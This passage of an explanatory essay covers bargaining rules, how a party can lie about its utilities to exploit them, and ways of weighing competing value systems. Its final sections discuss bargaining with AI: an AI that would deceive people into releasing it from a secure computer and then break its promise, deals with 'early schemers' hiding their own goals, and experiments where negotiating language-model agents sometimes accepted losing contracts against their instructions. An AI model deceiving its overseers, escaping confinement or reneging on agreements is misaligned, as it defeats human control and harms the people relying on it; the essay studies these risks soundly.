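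In the leaf trade, the Slug could claim that it has no use for fewer than 99 leaves and that 99 would satisfy it completely. Under Mutual Worth, a price of 99 then gives the Slug 1 point and the Galaxy 0.01, a total of 1.01. If the Galaxy pays less, the Slug scores nothing and the Galaxy scores at most 1. The price is therefore 99, and the Galaxy gets 1 of the 99 units of gain.

The other rules need slightly different lies:

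- Nash's solution would respond to the same claim with a lottery, in which the Slug has about a 50.5% chance of 99 leaves and otherwise loses its leaf for nothing. To get 99 for certain, the Slug must claim that any other deal would be at least 98 times as bad for it as this one would be good.
- For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with Armstrong's ideal points, the deal must look equal. The Galaxy gets a hundredth of its ideal gain at a price of 99, so the Slug must claim that 99 leaves would give it only a hundredth of what the whole galaxy would.

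Mutual Worth lets a liar take more, because it allows deals that leave one side worse off. Suppose the Slug claims that it would benefit only from a price of 199 leaves, and that any other deal would hurt it as much as this one would help. A price of 199 then has a total of 0.01 and no other deal has a total above 0, so that deal is chosen and the Galaxy ends up 99 units below its default.

Armstrong nevertheless thought the result worst for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Under that rule, the parties give up some of the possible gains for fairness, yet an honest party facing a liar gets barely more than the default "while thinking you got a good deal". If both sides lie in this way, they usually end up at the default. For example, a slug that insists on 99 leaves and a Galaxy that refuses to give more than 2 will not trade.

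Economists had found less dismal results when they limited the lies people could tell. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) lets two agents dividing several goods declare any utility function without increasing returns, and then applies a rule such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Any division the agents would reach if they had equal incomes and traded in a market according to their true preferences is also an equilibrium of the lying game, so neither agent could do better by telling a different lie. Sobel shows the same for the relative utilitarian rule in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends the result to agents who bring their own goods, as the Slug and the Galaxy do.

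The Slug's best lie is to claim that it sees no value in 98 leaves and a great deal in 99. These models exclude that lie because they don't let anyone claim such sharply increasing returns. They also leave out Mutual Worth, since they cover only rules that keep both sides at or above the default. A market wouldn't settle the terms of the leaf trade, because the Slug would sell its one leaf, and the Galaxy would buy it, at any price between 1 and 100.

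### Every rule is a menu

In *Lying in negotiations* (2014), Armstrong extended the result to all bargaining rules. Suppose X is honest and Y knows X's utility function. An outcome is now admissible if the agreed rule would lead X to it with some possible partner. Y can get any admissible outcome by pretending to be that partner.

The proof follows almost directly from the definition, but it shows that when the parties agree on a rule, they are fixing the set of outcomes from which a liar will choose. Neither giving up Pareto optimality nor using a default that the liar cannot change prevents this, although the default may leave the liar fewer outcomes.

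A menu can still be designed so that lying doesn't help. Under random dictatorship, a lottery selects one party, who then makes all the decisions. Y's claims make a difference only if Y is selected, and then Y does best by telling the truth. In the leaf trade, a fair coin would decide whether the Galaxy takes the leaf for nothing or the Slug takes the whole galaxy, and the Galaxy would hardly accept those terms. If the dictator may choose only deals that the other side prefers to the default, the incentive to lie returns, because the Slug could claim that its leaf was worth 50 and the Galaxy would have to give at least that much for it.

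*Lying in negotiations* suggests that only variants of random dictatorship are safe from lies, and that they lose much of the gain from trade. Dutta, Peters and Sen, in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a new proof of a theorem by Hylland that supports the first point. The theorem states that random dictatorship is the only safe method that also meets a weak unanimity condition, which roughly requires the method to pick any outcome that everyone likes best. Without that condition, other methods are safe too. For example, if custom fixed the price of a leaf at 30 and each side could only accept or refuse, neither would gain by lying. But no trade would happen if that price were too high for the buyer or too low for the seller.

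The first of Armstrong's four remedies is to use rules that are hard to exploit, described as "the counsel of despair" because they give up most of the gains. Another is to discover the other side's true utility function from its code, history or reactions, and perhaps to refuse risky deals with anyone who makes this difficult. This works against a slug that lies about wanting 99 leaves, but not against one that has changed itself to really want them.

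The remaining two remedies take away the knowledge that a liar relies on. One is to hide one's own preferences. A Slug that doesn't know what its leaf is worth to the Galaxy might hold out for 150 leaves. Under Mutual Worth that deal has a total of 0.5, compared with 1 if the Galaxy takes the leaf for nothing, so the Slug would lose its leaf. The other is to deal with many partners, since a single false utility function is unlikely to work on all of them. One reader commented that people commonly use every remedy except the first, and that repeated dealings also let them punish liars by damaging their reputations. Armstrong hoped that if people didn't know each other's preferences, one rule might turn out to be best, with the largest gains from trade and the smallest rewards for lying.

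## Merging value systems and bargaining with AI, up to 2026

A single agent that is unsure which values are right has the same problem of scale as the Slug and the Galaxy. Suppose you are 99% confident in average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average welfare, and 1% confident in total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. You can create one person with a welfare of 10, or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. These options score 10 and 1 under average utilitarianism, and 10 and 1,000 under total utilitarianism. Weighted by your confidence, the scores are 10 and 10.99. You would create the thousand people because total utilitarianism, which you think is almost certainly wrong, produces bigger numbers.

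In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), Armstrong uses a similar case to present the Oxford project's work on scaling, which he did with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill.

### Scales for competing values

Each method is based on how well a value system would do under every policy the agent could follow. Min–max normalisation uses only the best and worst policies. Mean–max normalisation sets 0 at the average over all policies, which is the expected result of a random policy, and 1 at the best. Armstrong preferred this method because an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. The worst outcome seems less relevant, and a scale that depends on it may invite extortion. Variance normalisation gives every value system the same average squared distance from its mean. A fourth method equalises the average difference in value between two randomly chosen policies.

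In the leaf trade, if one agent controls everything and every division of the goods is equally likely, the other three methods give the same lopsided result as min–max, with the Galaxy ending up with only the original leaf. These methods depend only on the possible outcomes, so who owned what makes no difference.

Armstrong (2019), in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, found that most of the methods can be interpreted in the same way. Each of these methods divides a value system's utility by the most utility the system would give up, by accepting losses elsewhere, to replace one outcome with another.

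| Method | Outcome it would pay to avoid | Outcome it would pay to get |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max | an enemy with opposite preferences decides everything | it decides everything |
| Mean–max | a random policy | it decides everything |
| Mean difference | the worse of two random outcomes | the better of the two |
| Mutual Worth | the default | it decides everything |

This reading helps explain why min–max and Mutual Worth treat the Galaxy so differently. The Galaxy would give up 1,000,100 units to take control from an enemy, since it would otherwise lose everything it owns, but only 100 units to move from the default to full control. The Slug would give up about a million leaves in either case. Their weights are therefore almost equal under min–max, while Mutual Worth favours the Galaxy by 10,000 to 1. Armstrong says variance normalisation and the Nash solution don't fit this reading because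 they depend on squares of utility.

Normalising by variance can also change a value system's weight because of an irrelevant detail. Suppose an agent will face one of two yes-or-no decisions, with equal probability. One value system cares only about the first decision and another only about the second, and they start with equal variance. Now suppose that when the second decision comes up, the agent will also notice whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue. Its policy can then give a different answer for each colour. Random answers partly cancel out, which halves the second value system's variance and raises its weight by about 41%. Min–max and mean–max don't have this problem. Min–max is also the only method in the comparison that stays the same when someone adds an exact copy of an existing policy.

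One commenter suggested making a dollar worth the same to every value system, so that far-fetched best and worst cases wouldn't determine the weights. The commenter then noticed that this can leave a value system with nothing. A value system with diminishing returns gains more from each dollar when it has few, so its weight falls as it gets poorer. The commenter also suggested dividing some of the resources equally for now and leaving the rest until people understand the problem better.

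### Variance and equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively defend variance normalisation in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). They start from a "principle of equal say", under which theories you are equally confident in should have equal influence over your decisions.

They first use this principle to reject mean–max. If one theory rates nine options at 1 and one at 0, and another rates nine at 0 and one at 1, the theories are mirror images and should have equal influence. But the distance from the mean to the best option is 0.1 for the first theory and 0.9 for the second, so mean–max gives the first theory nine times the weight. Variance and min–max both treat the theories equally.

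Min–max fails on a different example. Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Under min–max, the lie is as bad on the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the second, so she shouldn't lie, even if her confidence in the first theory were 0.000001%. The first theory has this much influence because it places nearly all options at one end of its scale or the other. This gives it a large variance, so variance normalisation reduces its weight.

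In Treutlein's summary, the formal argument treats the value systems as voters who submit utility functions for a joint decision. Under strong assumptions about how little is known beforehand, giving the utility functions equal variance gives each voter the same chance of changing which option wins. MacAskill and colleagues formalise equal say in two ways, and normalising variance is the only method they can derive from reasonable assumptions in both.

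They prefer to set the scale across all the situations an agent might face, for much the same reason that Armstrong wanted to set it before the coin toss in the aircraft carrier example. Setting the scale separately for each situation can lead the agent to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Doing so also prevents any decision from mattering more to one theory than to another. Their version averages the variance over the possible situations. Splitting a situation into two identical ones leaves that average unchanged, so their version should avoid the problem with the star.

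Giving each theory an equal say is a reasonable aim for someone who doesn't want to favour any of them, though MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. In a bargain, the parties are real and can refuse, and the Galaxy would refuse to give the Slug equal influence.

### Treutlein's reply

Treutlein makes this point with a small example in the report written in 2018 and revised in 2023. Two players each choose between their favourite action and an alternative. By default, both choose their favourite.

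| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose their favourite | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 switches | −1 | 3 |
| Only player 2 switches | −3 | −1 |
| Both switch | −4 | 2 |

Player 1's average is −2 and player 2's is 1, but their variances are equal, so scaling leaves their relative weights unchanged. The sum is largest when only player 1 switches. Player 1 then falls from 0 to −1 and gets nothing in return.

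The example is a little too easy, since player 1 could not have gained from any outcome. But the problem remains if player 2's switch gives player 1 half a unit instead of taking 3 away. Some lotteries then benefit both players, yet variance normalisation makes both switch, which leaves player 1 at −0.5 and player 2 at 2.

In an appendix, Treutlein makes the same complaint about Armstrong's rule, that it doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. Armstrong had defended the rule by arguing that an agent that doesn't know its future partners should look at the average. Treutlein replies that even an agent with very little information has some beliefs about whom it will meet, and that a rational agent will stay out if it expects to lose given those beliefs.

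The appendix also denies that maximising a sum is a special merit. When lotteries are available, every Pareto optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum, including the outcomes that Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule pick. Treutlein would therefore choose the outcome first and calculate the weights from it. If the Slug has square-root utility, for example, Nash's price is about 37.4 leaves. A sum in which one point of the Slug's utility counts as much as 12.2 units for the Galaxy gives the same price. (With linear utilities the weights are equal, but they fit every price from 1 to 100, so one still has to remember which price the rule chose.)

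Uncertainty about future games doesn't require Armstrong's rule either. The parties can apply Nash's solution to what they expect to get from all the games together. In the aircraft carrier example, two players who did this before the coin toss would agree that whoever has the option takes the carrier, which is what Armstrong wanted.

In another of Treutlein's examples, two players with the same utility function share a gain of 1 with a third player. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to the pair and half to the third player, as if the pair were one person. Nash's product includes both members of the pair, so it gives them two thirds. If a thousand citizens of the Galaxy with identical preferences bargained as separate players, the Nash price of the leaf would fall from 50.5 to about 1.1. Nash's solution can thus respond to the number of players on a side, if not to their wealth, although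 the Slug could also add players to its side.

### When one side can take what it wants

A guarantee that nobody ends up below the default offers little protection if the default is bad. So far the wormhole has protected the Slug's leaf. Suppose instead that the Galaxy can seize it at a cost of 10 units. If the talks fail, the Slug has no leaf and the Galaxy is 90 units better off than before. A deal can now save only the 10 units that seizure would cost. At a price of t leaves, the Slug gains t and the Galaxy gains 10 − t, so the Nash price is 5 instead of 50.5. As long as seizing the leaf is worthwhile, the price is half the cost of seizure, so the Slug gets nothing if seizure costs nothing.

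The Slug would do better if it could eat its leaf before the fleet arrived, because the Galaxy would then gain nothing by attacking and the price would return to 50.5. Under Mutual Worth, the threat makes no difference because the Slug was already giving up its leaf for nothing.

Some researchers in AI safety expect people to be in the Slug's position, facing an AI that can take what it wants with almost no loss to itself. Their standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI would keep a bargain only if doing so produced more paperclips. People might have something to offer at first, such as letting it out of a secure computer in return for half of the reachable universe. But the AI would have to keep its side of the bargain later, when it was free and doing so would only mean fewer paperclips.

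The AI's promise could help only if people could tell whether this particular AI would keep it, and released the AI only if it would. If they were guessing, they would also release an AI that intended to cheat, and it would keep everything. People who could read an AI's intentions that well could probably build one that shared their aims, and wouldn't need the bargain. Asking for less, such as a single star system, may not help, because even that tiny fraction of what the AI could reach would make a great many paperclips. This assumes the AI values resources linearly, like the parties in the leaf trade. An AI with sharply diminishing returns would lose little by sparing a star system.

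Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, objects to the comparison between humans and ants that people often use to argue that a powerful AI wouldn't bother to trade with us. Ants could clean pipes, repair cracks and keep other insects off crops, and humans can't get most of this by force. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or around $3 of sugar. Grace estimates that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, whereas an AI could tell us these things.

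In the leaf trade, this means replacing the leaf with work that the Slug can refuse to do. The Galaxy then gains little by seizing things, and the Slug keeps its bargaining position. The argument holds as long as the work is worth more than whatever keeps the worker alive. If the Slug eats a leaf a day and its work is worth half a unit, the Galaxy would rather have the leaf. Grace concedes that AI systems may eventually do everything people can do, whereas people still can't do everything ants can. Even so, Grace thinks people might remain useful in small ways for some time after AI becomes very powerful.

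In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik bases each side's default, the payoff it expects without a deal, on its chance of winning a fight. In his example, ecologists who want to preserve ecosystems and animal welfarists who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals race to control the first AI with general human abilities, and the winner decides the future. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so with odds of 80 to 20, the ecologists' default is 80 and the welfarists' is 20. Both can do better by compromising, because each can give up what it cares about least. With the trade-off that Tomasik assumes, Nash's solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Tomasik doesn't call this fair, and uses the phrase "might makes right" to describe how compromises depend on power.

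Using the odds of winning a war also makes the price in the leaf trade depend on relative power, as Armstrong wanted. If the Slug had a one-in-a-million chance of winning everything, its default would be worth about one leaf, and the Nash price would also be about one leaf. With a chance of one in 100,000, it would get about ten leaves. A Slug with square-root utility and a one-in-a-million chance would settle for a third of a leaf, because a remote chance of a galaxy means little to it. Someone still has to estimate the odds, and Tomasik notes that each side has reasons to exaggerate its own chances.

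### People as the Galaxy

Work since 2025 has often treated the AI, rather than humanity, as the weaker party. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that secretly have goals of their own but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. People could offer them something in return for help against more dangerous successors. A weak AI has less to give up than a stronger one, which might demand a large share of control over the future. A reader of the piece argued that such deals could take an extremely small fraction of all future resources if the AI has diminishing returns. Such an AI resembles the slug that wants two leaves and has no use for a third.

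Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* mentions money and computing power as things people could offer AI systems, and notes that these systems currently have no right to pursue goals of their own. Without property rights, an AI can't be sure of keeping what it earns. One proposal is a foundation whose trustees would hold assets for AI systems, ideally with some legal remedy if the trustees broke their word.

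The AI also has to believe the offer. Developers often lie to AI systems in tests and control most of what the systems see, so an AI could reasonably suspect that the offer is another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that companies state publicly when they intend to be honest with their models. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that less depends on long-term promises.

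The stronger party has to pay more when the weaker party distrusts it. Suppose the Slug must hand over its leaf first and thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of being paid. It then needs a promise of at least 10 leaves, which raises the Nash price from 50.5 leaves to 55. If it thinks the chance is one in fifty, the price is 75, and at one in a hundred no price benefits both sides. An honest Galaxy would therefore pay something to make its promises believable.

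The Galaxy might also feed the Slug without any bargain. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers a million people who each own a galaxy and care a thousand times more about their own projects than about a good they all value. Alone, each would spend everything on their own projects. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a thousand times more value. Similarly, if a million citizens each value a leaf for the Slug at a thousandth of a unit, together they value it at 1,000 units. The leaf takes one unit to provide, so they would vote to feed the Slug, though a lone tyrant with the same feelings would not.

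Forethought adds that trade between two parties with linear values and separate goals can at most double what each gets. That limit applies only if they own equal amounts. At a price of 50.5, the Slug multiplies its wealth by 50.5, while the Galaxy's grows by about 0.005%.

### Negotiations between language models

Recent experiments have tested what happens when AI negotiators differ in ability. They provide little evidence about the effects of differences in wealth or force, because either side could refuse a deal and neither could seize anything.

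In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Four markets ran in parallel. In two of them every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The one market whose deals were honored produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. People rated the deals about equally fair with either model, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale whose midpoint, 4, meant fair. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents may not notice that they are losing.

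*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that larger Qwen models got better deals, both as buyers and as sellers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, against the same seller, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. The advantage of a stronger model is less reliable between models from different companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models.

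Patience mattered far more than ability. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose from delay, and these settings explained 90% of the variation in shares that their design produced. Treutlein notes that the less patient side has less bargaining power in the haggling model that supports Nash's solution. Patience could therefore supply the exponents that the weighted Nash solution needs, and an impatient Slug would do badly against a Galaxy that can wait.

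The right to refuse also protects an agent only if it rejects bad offers. The strongest models never accepted a contract that lost them money, but in 19.2% of the negotiations between the weakest models, one side did, although its instructions were to reject such offers.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents the other side's preferences. The agents understood this information and often responded to it, but they didn't reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. By contrast, a liar in Armstrong's proof would have used the same information to take nearly all the gains.
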